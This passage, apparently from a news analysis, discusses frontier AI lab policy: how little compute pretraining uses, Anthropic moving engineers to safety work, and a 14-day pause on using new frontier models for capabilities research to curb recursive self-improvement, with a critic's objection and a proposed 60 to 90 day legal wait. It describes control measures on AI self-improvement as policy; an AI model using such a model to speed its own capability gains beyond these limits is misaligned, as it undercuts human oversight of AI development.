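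Delaying one pretraining run may free only a small part of a company's chips. If SemiAnalysis is right that pretraining takes about 7% of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, either company could stop all pretraining and still have the other 93% for RL, experiments and customers. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, but the news reports don't cover what it did with the chips.

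Amodei announced another restriction, which targets recursive self-improvement in the wide sense and applies to neither training stage. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which projects qualify. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.
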